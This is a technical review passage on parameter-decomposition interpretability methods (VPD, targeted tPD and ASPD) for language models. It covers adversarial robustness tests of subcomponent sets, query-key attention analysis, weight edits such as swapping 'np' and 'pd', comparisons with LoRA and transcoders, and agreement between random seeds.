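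The six subcomponents form two interpretable pathways. Four of the subcomponents carry information about gender. Two in the first MLP layer respond to "princess", and two in the last attention layer move the information to "lost" and raise the probability of "her". Removing the last of these four from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". One of the four responds to women's names and words associated with women, but also to some apparently scientific text, so it is less specific than this account suggests.

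The other two subcomponents are in the third MLP layer. One responds to verbs and the other raises the probability of object pronouns. The verb subcomponent's importance depends on context. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is important at the first "like", which is a verb, but not at the second.

The same six subcomponents still predict "her" when given a new prompt that begins "The lady lost", so a test on new inputs would not have revealed the problem. But the adversarial search found a way to remove parts of the other subcomponents that almost eliminated "her" from the predictions. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six are enough to promote "her" but do not suppress other pathways that promote different words.

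A search that used random masks but no adversarial ones also missed the problem. It kept 14 subcomponents, and the probability of "her" again fell below 0.0005 under attack.

The set of 150 subcomponents is much more robust, but the attack still lowers the probability from 0.586 to 0.443, so the set is incomplete. A longer attack might lower the probability further, since both the training and this test used only four search steps. The size of the set also depends on how strongly the search penalises importance, so 150 is not a count of all the subcomponents that matter.

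Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the experiment with "The prince lost", where the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The robust set had 160 subcomponents, and 95 of them also appeared at the same token position in the set for the princess. The search without adversarial masks again found six. When they ran the princess prompt with the prince's six subcomponents, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun by default unless something in the text indicates otherwise.

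### Closing a bracket

The second case is the prompt "< u , v", after which the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The search with adversarial masks kept 158 subcomponents, compared with 14 without them. Those 14 subcomponents predicted ">" correctly when the importance values were used as masks but failed completely under adversarial masks.

Many of the 158 seem to specialise in closing delimiters. Removing two of them, both in the later MLP layers, from the full model cut the probability of ">" to 0.046. The model then favoured other delimiters such as ")", so it seemed to retain the information that something was open but not which symbol would close it.

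One check on this prompt does not depend on an attack. The 158 subcomponents include five through which the second attention layer writes its output at "v". Removing these five from the otherwise intact model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model depends on them. When the researchers removed them from the set of 158, the probability fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks but stayed at about 1.000 when the importance values served as masks. A researcher using the importance values as masks would have wrongly concluded that the model did not need this attention layer. The match between 0.015 and 0.021 is less informative than it looks, because adversarial masks lower probabilities in general.

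### Implications for other subnetwork methods

In their forum post, Bushnaq and colleagues write that these results cast "some doubt" on the subnetworks found by most other methods. Those methods check that a behaviour survives when everything outside a mask is removed, but they do not search for combinations of the removed parts that would destroy it.

The princess and bracket results show that a very incomplete explanation can pass this kind of check. Other researchers' work supports this conclusion. Drori's pronoun circuits, for example, did well on sentences like those used to find them but often failed on others. But Bushnaq and colleagues tested only sets of VPD subcomponents in one small model, on a few prompts, and did not attack subnetworks produced by other methods.

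Most earlier methods also train one mask on many examples. A mask for a single prompt can more easily use a shortcut, because it only has to get one prediction right. Those methods may therefore suffer less from this problem, though the experiments don't measure how much less.

The set sizes are not entirely comparable either. In the princess case, the penalty on importance was 1.0 in the search that found six subcomponents and 0.09 in the search that found 150, so the penalty may explain part of the difference. The bracket case is a fairer comparison because the penalties were closer, at 0.1 and 0.05. The search without adversarial masks still kept less than a tenth as many subcomponents, so the masks probably account for most of the difference.

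Both searches rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the model's own probabilities, so a score above the full model's does not distinguish a faithful set of subcomponents from an unfaithful one. Bushnaq and colleagues also treat it as a warning sign that small sets often outperform the full model, as when six subcomponents raise the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.895, but the set of 150 raises it further, to 1.000. Training the importance values to match all the model's probabilities at that position, which VPD's loss code also permits, would remove the incentive to exceed the model's probability for "her".

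The criticism applies to the claim that the parts outside a subnetwork play no role in the behaviour, but not to weaker claims. The six subcomponents are sufficient to predict "her" when everything else is removed, and an attack on the other parts does not change that. Edge pruning also makes a weaker claim, because it looks for the connections that distinguish two versions of a prompt and leaves the rest of the model running.

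### Harmless interference

An attack can also make parts look important when they are not. In networks that compute in superposition, like those in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, circuits that are inactive on an input still add a little interference to the output. These contributions are mostly unrelated and largely cancel, but an unrestricted search can undo the cancellation, as in the example of 10,000 parts. The problem grows with the size of the network. With effects of 0.001 each, half in each direction, the changes are:

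| Inactive circuits | Typical change with random masks | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 5 |

The largest change grows in proportion to the number of circuits, while the typical change grows with its square root. In a large enough network, nearly every circuit would therefore count as important under the strictest form of the any-combination rule.

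Bushnaq and colleagues accept this objection, which is why their test uses the same masks for many passages. Interference differs between inputs, so masks that make it add up on one passage should have little effect on most others. A real flaw in the decomposition, such as a mislabelled part that many predictions depend on, should damage predictions across many passages.

They give the example of an edit meant to remove a model's knowledge of biology by deleting subcomponents that are important only in texts about biology. The edit would be very unlikely to match the interference on an unrelated text by chance, and if it did, the model would misbehave only on that text. But if the importance values were systematically wrong, the edit could change the model's behaviour on many other subjects.

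Sharing the masks does not completely prevent the search from exploiting interference. The search adjusts at least one multiplier for each of the 38,912 subcomponents, and the test includes only 65,536 token positions, so some of the 40.2-nat divergence could come from interference specific to those passages. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage on the same text they used to find the masks. Applying the masks to new text would show how much of the damage is systematic.

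The objection is stronger in the princess case because there is only one prompt, so the masks cannot be shared across prompts. The researchers instead restricted the attack to subcomponents that VPD had already marked as active on that prompt, and gave all the others random masks. This excludes interference from thousands of inactive subcomponents, but not interference among the several hundred active ones. So some of the 150 may only protect the prediction from unusual combinations.

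### How much robustness is enough?

Bushnaq and colleagues have no settled answer, but they suggest considering the removals that people are likely to make in practice. Complete robustness would then be unnecessary, as long as those removals were unlikely to include a damaging combination.

On this view, faithfulness is a matter of degree. Inactive circuits play some part in the computation, because they change the output under rare combinations of removals. Leaving them out makes an explanation slightly less faithful but much shorter, which Bushnaq and colleagues usually consider worthwhile. They also suggest replacing a fixed importance value with one that depends on how much error a researcher will accept, so a single decomposition could provide both short, approximate explanations and longer, more accurate ones.

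The number of search steps is a poor way to set the requirement. If a decomposition withstands 20 steps but fails after 160, some combinations of ablations damage the model, but we can't tell from this whether anyone would ever use them. Someone removing a model's knowledge of biology needs to know the effect of ablations that resemble that edit, while someone combining explanations of different prompts needs the model to work when it keeps only the parts important for those prompts.

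Researchers could test this last requirement directly by keeping only the subcomponents that are important for any of several prompts, then running the model on each prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a similar approach for future training, concentrating the search for damaging masks on sets of subcomponents that are important for other inputs in the same batch. Such a search would be less able to exploit interference, and it would test the combinations that matter for explaining the whole model.

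## Attention, editing and extraction as tests of the components

If we know what a component reads, what it writes and when the model's output depends on it, we should be able to predict the effect of changing it. The change should alter the intended behaviour without affecting the model's outputs on other inputs. This is a stricter test than reconstructing the model's output, which a lookup table can do.

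### Splitting an attention score into pairs

Because VPD writes the query and key matrices as sums of subcomponents, an attention score (the dot product of a query and a key) is also a sum, with one term for each pair of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent. Let x be the activation at the current token and y the activation at an earlier one. Leaving aside the small Δ-components and the usual division by a constant, the score in head h is

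Σ (v_c · x)(u_c,h · R u_d,h)(v_d · y)

where the sum runs over query subcomponents c and key subcomponents d. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. A subcomponent reads a single direction v but writes a separate vector u into each head, so it can affect several heads at once.

Suppose a layer has two query subcomponents with inner activations of 2 and 1, and two key subcomponents with inner activations of 3 and 1. The middle factor in each product below is the dot product of the vectors that the query and key subcomponents write, after rotation.

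| | Key 1 | Key 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 | 2 × (−1) × 1 = −2 |
| Query 2 | 1 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

The score is 7.5. Removing query 1 lowers it to 3.5, while removing only the term for query 1 and key 1 lowers it to 1.5. The split applies to scores, not to shares of attention, because softmax compares each token's score with the others. A pair that adds the same amount to every score therefore doesn't change the shares.

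Bushnaq and colleagues used this split to study the second attention layer of their four-layer model, where VPD found 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, which form 720 possible pairs. Query 316 is important on 96.7% of tokens and key 329 on 99.8%. The term for this pair is large for tokens a short distance back and weak or negative for more distant ones. The pair shows this pattern in more than one head, including the one researchers would normally call the previous-token head because it gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token.

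Removing query subcomponent 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect. Removing query 316 does not single out key 329, because query 316 also forms pairs with the other 47 keys. Subtracting only the term for query 316 and key 329 from the attention scores also made attention to recent tokens collapse across the heads, which is better evidence that this pair is responsible.

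Query 316 has at least one other use. When paired with key 119, which is important on brackets, punctuation, newlines and some common words, it directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, usually at longer distances. Attending to the previous token is therefore a function of a query-key pair, not of either subcomponent alone. The heads' value and output matrices overlap little more than random matrices would, which weakly suggests that several heads attend to the previous token to copy different information from it.

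### A detector for "it is" and "there is"

Query 308 in the same layer is active on "is", "was", "seems" and other verbs that link a subject to a description. It is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes earlier, as in "there is a problem", and usually unimportant after "he", "she" or "they". The pair terms explain the difference. A query can change the attention pattern only if some token has a key that matches it, so even a strongly active query may have no effect.

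Query 308 interacts most strongly with key 218, which responds to "it", and key 485, which responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Both interactions are strongest in one head, weaker in a second and almost absent from the rest, so this computation is much less spread out across heads than attention to the previous token.

The detector is crude, since a verb late in a passage can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The evidence for the detector comes from interaction strengths and manually inspected examples, with no ablation like the one for query 316. Bushnaq and colleagues did not trace what later layers do with the information.

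Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested query-key pairs by removing them from the weights. They used activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which ties each rank-one piece of the weights to a feature of the activations. In GPT-2 Small's name-copying task, one attention head attends to the repeated name, which helps later heads avoid predicting it. Removing one query component and one key component greatly reduced that attention. In another head, they suppressed the induction pattern by removing a query component for names and a key component for tokens that follow names.

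### Turning emoticons into surprised faces

To test whether they could change a behaviour as well as describe it, Bushnaq and colleagues edited their model by hand to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". Colons and equals signs have many other uses, so the edit had to depend on context. The researchers found six subcomponents in the third MLP layer's output matrix that are active on the first character of an emoticon and barely active on the same character elsewhere. They picked one, kept the direction v that it reads and replaced the direction u that it writes:

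W′ = W − (u + αô)vᵀ

Here ô is the unit vector in the direction the final matrix uses for the token "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The new write vector is −αô, with a minus sign because this subcomponent's inner activation is negative on emoticons. If the activation is −2 and α is 3, the edited subcomponent adds 6ô to the residual stream and so favours "o".

They compared the edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank matrix to add to them. They trained LoRA on the same weight matrix to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon while leaving other predictions unchanged. Each training example contained the start of an emoticon and the 20 tokens on either side. The table shows which method better balanced predicting "o" with preserving other predictions.

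| LoRA training examples | Side effects on the surrounding 40 tokens | Side effects on text in general |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | LoRA better | Manual edit better |
| 947 | LoRA better | LoRA better |

The manual edit therefore did better in only one of the four comparisons. It was the first editing technique the researchers tried, and they suspect that some of its side effects arise because one more layer processes the new signal before the output. But they chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them, so they call the example "cherry picked".

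The comparison also depends on the decomposition because Bushnaq and colleagues used the chosen subcomponent's importance to select both the training examples and the positions where they measured success. LoRA's ten examples were therefore not labelled independently. The scores also do not measure how the edit affects emoticons that this subcomponent misses, some of which the other five may handle.

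Goodfire presents the edit as a demonstration that VPD finds real computational machinery, while the paper says more cautiously that VPD shows "some promise" for editing. The result supports the claim that v picks out the beginnings of emoticons, but it gives little evidence of what the subcomponent originally did with that information, because the edit discarded u. A direction from an ordinary classifier trained to detect emoticons might have worked as well as v, but the experiment did not test this.

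### Fine-tuning in the component basis

In exploratory work from August 2026, a researcher tried a more restricted edit on the same model and decomposition, which kept every read and write direction fixed and trained only multipliers on existing subcomponents. A multiplier of 1 leaves a subcomponent unchanged, 0 removes it and a negative number reverses what it writes. The goal was to raise the loss on German text to 10.83 nats, the level of uniform guessing, while raising the loss on English by less than 0.1 nats.

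The researcher began with 16 subcomponents that seemed related to German. A language model had labeled them from examples, and most of the labels described foreign text in general. Only one label mentioned German alone. Training just that subcomponent's multiplier, which became negative, reached the goal with about four tokens of German text. LoRA applied to all the decomposed matrices needed 32 tokens.

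This comparison is not a fair measure of how much data each method needs, because VPD had already trained on a large sample of text that included German. The side effects are more informative. The training objective mistakenly protected only English. Both LoRA and the 16 multipliers often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian, but the single negative multiplier left French and Spanish almost unchanged. LoRA still damaged the other languages when restricted to the matrix that contains the German subcomponent, so choosing the right matrix was not enough to protect them.

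The single multiplier damaged performance on Italian, which no one would have expected from the subcomponent's label. The researcher looked more closely at the text that activates the subcomponent and found signs that it responds to Italian too. Predictions based on the label were therefore right for two of the three side effects, and the wrong one revealed a mistake in the label. Directions from a sparse autoencoder might have given equally good predictions, but the researcher did not test them. Multipliers add no new directions, so they are better suited to suppressing or strengthening an ability than to teaching a new one.

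### Decomposing only what chosen inputs need

Fully decomposing a model takes a lot of compute when the goal is to edit one behaviour. In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey published a method that needs less, targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), which searches only for the parts a model uses on chosen inputs. Running an ordinary decomposition on those inputs alone, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* did with two sentences about sport, would be the simplest approach, but it would not determine what the components do on other inputs.

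The matrix W from the first section, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), shows the problem. Suppose the only target input is (1, 1), whose correct output is (4, 4). Piece A reproduces this output, but so does a false piece F that reads only the first coordinate and writes (4, 4).

| Input | W | W after removing A | W after removing F |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) | (−2, −6) |

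Both removals erase the output on the target input, but removing F also damages the other input. tPD rules out pieces like F by training on two streams of data, the target inputs and a sample of the model's ordinary training text. The Δ-component is a small leftover in VPD, but in tPD it can be large because it holds every mechanism that the target inputs do not use.

On target inputs, the subcomponents must reproduce the output without Δ. As in VPD, the program searches for the most damaging way to remove Δ and the unimportant subcomponents. On ordinary text, Δ always stays whole, and the program removes random amounts of the unimportant subcomponents. The penalty on importance applies to both streams but never to Δ, so the penalty is lowest when a mechanism used only on ordinary text stays in Δ. In the example, F would be important on (1, −1) and add to the penalty there, while A would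 not.

In the compressed-computation network with 100 functions, decomposing only the parts for three inputs took about 500 training steps, compared with about 2,500 for the full decomposition.

### A model that handles only CSS

Vigouroux and Sharkey then applied tPD to the same four-layer language model that VPD had decomposed, with CSS code as the target. They removed comments from the code so that tPD would not pick up mechanisms for ordinary English. tPD found 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 in the full decomposition, and used about 7% as much computing power. On average, 89.6 of tPD's subcomponents were active at each position.

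They next ran the model with only these subcomponents. On CSS, its predictions had a KL divergence of about 0.6 nats from the original model's. On every other language they tried, the divergence was at least 2 nats, and the model tended to repeat one token, such as "the" in English text or "count" in Python. The subcomponents therefore contain much of what the model needs for CSS, but far too little for the other languages. Even on CSS, the divergence is about three times that in the earlier example, where probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 both became 0.5.

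Removing the ability to write CSS from the full model is harder than extracting it, because many of the 1,638 subcomponents also help with other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for subcomponents that were often active on CSS and rarely on anything else. One helps predict units such as "px" after a number. Another is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, so it must depend on more than the spaces. Removing these subcomponents one at a time worsened predictions on CSS and left those on other languages nearly unchanged. The examples were chosen from a shortlist, and the experiment did not remove the model's whole ability to write CSS.

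### Erasing and swapping "np" and "pd"

The most precise edits targeted two very common lines of Python code. A model should predict "np" after "import numpy as" and "pd" after "import pandas as". Vigouroux and Sharkey used only these two prompts as the target for a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its embeddings.

tPD found 248 subcomponents. Some mattered for only one of the prompts, and others for both. The ones that mattered for both included general-purpose parts, such as subcomponents that are active at the start of every line. Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt completely suppressed its completion, while the divergence on other text stayed below 0.01 nats. For comparison, the researchers also ran a decomposition on the two prompts alone, without ordinary text or Δ. Its subcomponents reproduced both completions correctly, but removing them did heavy damage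 on other text, as removing F does in the example.

They then tried to exchange the two completions. If u₁v₁ᵀ is a subcomponent specific to the numpy prompt and u₂v₂ᵀ is one specific to pandas, the edit replaces their sum with

s·u₂v₁ᵀ + (1/s)·u₁v₂ᵀ

The number s corrects for differences in activation. If the numpy subcomponent has an inner activation of 2 on its prompt and the pandas one has 4, then s is 2, so u₂ still reaches the residual stream at its usual strength. Vigouroux and Sharkey made this change to two pairs, one in the value matrix of a late attention layer and one in an MLP output matrix. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code. On most other tokens the divergence stayed below 0.1 nats, and the model still predicted "np" and "pd" in unrelated contexts where it had done so before.

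The swap is a stricter test than the erasure. tPD's training directly penalises subcomponents that affect ordinary text, which partly trains for clean removal, but it does not reward clean swaps. The swap also reuses both original write directions, so unlike the emoticon edit, it tests what the subcomponents write as well as what they read. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried it on only these two pairs, which they had picked in advance as promising.

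### What a successful edit proves

Editing can succeed in places that have no special connection to a behaviour. Hase and colleagues had found that locating a fact did little to predict where an edit would work. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the converse, whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. They tried to make Alpaca-7B, a chatbot based on LLaMA, answer more truthfully. They first trained a classifier on the output of each of its 1,024 attention heads and picked the 16 heads whose classifiers best separated true answers from false ones.

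Adding a fixed vector to the outputs of these heads worked much better than doing the same at random heads, which looked like strong evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as an edit spread over all the heads. They also tried editing 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. Editing a single head was enough for five of the 24, and none of those five had scored well with the classifier.

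A trained edit can thus send a new signal through many different places. The component edits were much less able to do this, because the emoticon edit and the swap involved no training after the decomposition and the German edit trained only one number. But the fixed vectors involved no such training either, and their apparent advantage at the chosen heads was still misleading. Wang and Veitch suspect that it arose because they had used the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the vectors. An edit that takes both its location and its directions from one decomposition could have a similar advantage, so it needs a comparison with directions from another method. The decomposition without ordinary text provides that comparison for the erasure of "np" and "pd", but the swap has no such control.

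Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that "np" is a relatively easy target because it is a single token that follows a short, fixed string. Knowledge about a person or a country can come up in many wordings, and duplicates of it may survive an edit. The edits are good evidence that particular directions control particular completions, but weak evidence that the method would find all of a model's knowledge about a subject.

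Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models and trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each matrix's output. They picked features at random to avoid choosing convenient targets, then removed the components with the largest estimated effect on those features. They divided the change in the chosen features by the change in all the others. The table compares this ratio with the result of removing the same number of random components. A value of 1 means the selected components did no better than random ones.

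| Model | VPD, one feature | ASPD, one feature | VPD, sets of features | ASPD, sets of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.9 | 6.7 | 0.8 | 11.1 |

By this measure, VPD's components were no better for editing than random ones. But the test did not use the components that Bushnaq and colleagues had found, and VPD may have trained badly on the two larger models. When a language model was given the task of picking the odd one out among examples that activate a component, it did about as well as guessing for those two models. For GPT-2 Small it scored 37%, compared with 20% for guessing, so the poor editing result for that model is harder to dismiss.

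The test may also favour ASPD, because ASPD learns to reproduce the matrix's output, which is where Cao and colleagues measured the features, while VPD learns to preserve the model's final predictions. But adding ASPD's objective to VPD did not solve the problem, as the values for single features were then 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1. The emoticon and German edits show that some VPD components support useful changes, but on this evidence, a component picked for a randomly chosen feature probably would not.

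## Whether the components are unique and what fixes them

If one run of a decomposition finds a subcomponent that responds to linking verbs, a second run with a different random seed may not find a similar one. It would then be unclear whether the first run had found a part of the model or an accident of training. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to explanations, which are identifiable if only one meets the chosen criteria. For parameter decomposition, the question is whether another seed, another number of subcomponents or another method would find the same parts.

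For the matrix W from the first section, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), the inputs can determine which split is best. If every input lies along (1, 1) or (1, −1), pieces A and B are the best split, because each input then needs one piece instead of two. If every input lies along (1, 0) or (0, 1), a split by coordinates is better for the same reason. But if inputs can point in any direction, nearly all of them need two pieces under either split, so a penalty on the number of active pieces does not favor either one.

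### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit by deleting everything else. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate whose value matched the neuron's activation on every input. The 85 circuits had about 45,500 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 536 each. Different algorithms can compute XOR, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

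They also did the reverse, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that respond to interventions as the algorithm predicts. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for searches that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for searches that started from algorithms. Selecting the sparsest circuits still left more than one. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

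The circuit searches used a weak test, since a circuit only had to work with everything else deleted. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard under which leaving parts out must be justified, which is the aim of VPD's any-combination rule. Their results do not show how many explanations would satisfy that rule. Méloux and colleagues also question whether uniqueness is necessary. Someone who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

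### Feature splitting

Sparse autoencoders have a related problem called feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions a first one had learned. The first one's features were often combinations of features from a smaller dictionary, so the units researchers find depend on the dictionary size they choose. Transcoders can split features too. The any-combination rule should prevent this in VPD, much as it excludes a lookup table, because masks that leave extra copies partly switched on would spoil the prediction.

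Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with between half and four times as many subcomponents as in their main decomposition. Across this eightfold range, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction stayed about the same. The main decomposition's figure of 9,972 uses a different threshold, so it is not comparable with these counts. In transcoders with dictionaries of 4,000 and 32,000 entries, the number of active entries grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

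They also counted how often one part in a small decomposition had several counterparts in a large one. Two parts were counterparts if their write directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. This was true of 57.0% of the entries in the smaller per-layer transcoder, but only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run. The 2.7% is limited evidence against splitting, because even two VPD runs of the same size have an average best match just below 0.5, so many subcomponents probably have no counterpart. The constant count is better evidence, although two runs could each find 7,000 subcomponents and still find different ones.

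A constant count also cannot rule out merging, since VPD has no incentive to separate mechanisms that are always used together.

### Agreement between seeds

To compare two runs, Bushnaq and colleagues take each part in one run, find the most similar part in the other, and average these best cosine similarities:

(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Here aᵢ is one of the n parts in the first run and bⱼ is a part in the second. Identical runs would score 1.

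| Parts compared | Average best match |
|---|---|
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 |
| VPD before training, write or read directions | 0.13 |
| VPD before training, whole subcomponents | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on final predictions | 0.35 |
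| Per-layer transcoders, trained on layer outputs | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on layer outputs | 0.61 |

The VPD runs agree far more than chance, but only moderately. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their write and read directions, so whole subcomponents score lower than either direction alone. A score of 0.28 means at most about 28% of the subcomponents can have an exact counterpart in the other run, even if the rest have nothing in common.

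Some disagreement between runs is harmless because they find the same mechanism and only divide it differently. Suppose a mechanism passes a two-dimensional vector on unchanged. One run might split it into pieces along 0° and 90°, and another into pieces along 45° and 135°. Both pairs add up to the same matrix, but the cosine similarity between matched directions is only 0.71, and between matched pieces only 0.5.

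There is good evidence that the features a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared between seeds in a dictionary of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 entries, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. These unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same subspace each time.

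The unstable features also mattered less. Because they are active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable features, and still found a much smaller effect on the model's predictions. Many of the unstable features responded to word fragments or punctuation. Barez and colleagues likewise report that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare ones vary.

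Differences in how VPD runs divide the same mechanisms probably explain only part of the disagreement between runs. If they explained all of it, grouping subcomponents into larger components should restore most of the agreement, but it raised the score only from 0.28 to 0.32. The grouping method may be the reason for the small increase, since Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune it carefully and it ignores links between token positions. Comparing the subspaces that the subcomponents cover, as Gerasimov and colleagues did, would be a better test.

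Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. They suggest it may have a space of equally good, faithful ones, and they care more about faithfulness than about agreement between seeds. Agreement is not enough on its own, because a sparse autoencoder could learn "blue square" in every run even though the network reads colour and shape separately. But without agreement, a claim about one subcomponent, such as query 308 in the second attention layer, needs checking in another run before anyone treats that subcomponent as a unit of the model.

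### Agreement between targets

Targeted decomposition (tPD), which looks only for the parts that chosen inputs need, gives more stable results. Vigouroux and Sharkey applied it to the four-layer model that VPD had decomposed, using "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" as targets, first separately and then together. The joint run found 77 subcomponents, and 69 of them had a strong match in at least one of the separate runs:

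| Strong match in | Subcomponents |
|---|---|
| The numpy run only | 18 |
| The pandas run only | 19 |
| Both | 32 |
| Neither | 8 |

Two joint runs with different seeds also agreed strongly, especially on the read directions, but they agreed less on the write directions in the query and key matrices. This may be because rotating queries and keys by the same angle leaves every attention score unchanged. If the runs differed by a 60° rotation, for example, their write directions would have a similarity of only 0.5. Adversarial masks should discourage such rotations, because a rotated key also has to work with the original query, but Vigouroux and Sharkey still see signs of them.

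The stability may come partly from how narrow the task is. The same two prompts activate at least 1,708 subcomponents in the full VPD decomposition, but only 77 in tPD. One reason is that tPD can merge subcomponents that always act together on its target prompts. If two subcomponents always have inner activations of 2 and 4 on those prompts, a single subcomponent that writes 2u₁ + 4u₂ can replace both. The two might act separately on other text, so the 77 depend partly on the chosen prompts. They recur when the targets stay similar, but might be divided differently if the targets were broader.

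### Transcoders and the number of active parts

If several decompositions are possible, one reason to prefer one is that it reproduces the model with fewer active parts. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of their model with either VPD's important subcomponents or transcoders. They tested both per-layer transcoders, where each entry writes to one layer, and cross-layer transcoders, where an entry can write to several. For the same number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did. This was true whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP layer or total active parameters.

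The comparison favoured VPD because VPD trains to preserve the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally train to reproduce each layer's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on final predictions too, VPD no longer had a clear lead. The results then depended heavily on whether the transcoders received the original model's residual stream as input or the stream produced by the replaced layers, which contains those layers' errors. The table gives the increase in loss, in nats.

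| Method | Tested on the original stream | Tested on the stream with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original stream | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on the stream with errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

Transcoders can beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for, but they fail badly under the other. Each transcoder seems to learn to compensate for the errors of earlier ones as well as to imitate its own layer. VPD avoids this partly because its components come from the model's own weights. Its training also removes parts of randomly selected matrices, which creates conditions similar to both tests. VPD's consistent results are evidence of robustness, but they do not show that its components are the only correct ones.

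### Tying weight components to activation features

The matrix W had no best split until we knew which inputs it received. ASPD, which Cao and colleagues published in September 2026, uses this idea by learning a dictionary of activation features along with the weight components. Each component is active only when its paired feature is.

Let xₜ be the input to the matrix W at token t and rₜ the residual stream there. An encoder g turns rₜ into a list of feature activations, and a decoder d rebuilds rₜ from them. If s_c is 1 when feature c is active and 0 otherwise, the components' combined output is

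ŷₜ = Σ s_c (v_c · xₜ)u_c

and training minimises the average of

‖Wxₜ − ŷₜ‖² + λ‖rₜ − d(g(rₜ))‖²

The first term trains the active components to reproduce the matrix's output, and the second trains the features to describe the residual stream. On average, 32 features are active per token, and λ is 1 in the experiments.

Ideally, Cao and colleagues would measure how removing each component affects each feature, and train for a few strong links between them. With 24,576 components and as many features for one matrix of GPT-2 Small, they would have to measure about 604 million pairs at every training step. Pairing component c with feature c in advance avoids this calculation.

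A transcoder for a single matrix is a special case of this scheme in which λ is zero and v_c also determines when the component is active. Cao and colleagues trained this version as a comparison. They ran their tests on an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 Small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. The table gives intruder scores from the previous section's odd-one-out test, on which guessing would score 0.20.

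| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, counting only importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| VPD plus ASPD's output loss, same cut-off | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

VPD's components were also much more alike on Gemma, where the sets of tokens that activated an average pair overlapped by 44%, compared with 3% for ASPD. The 0.1 cut-off that Bushnaq and colleagues recommend helped VPD on GPT-2 Small but hardly at all on the larger models. VPD may do better with more training, since these runs used 2 billion tokens and the original decomposition used 13 billion.

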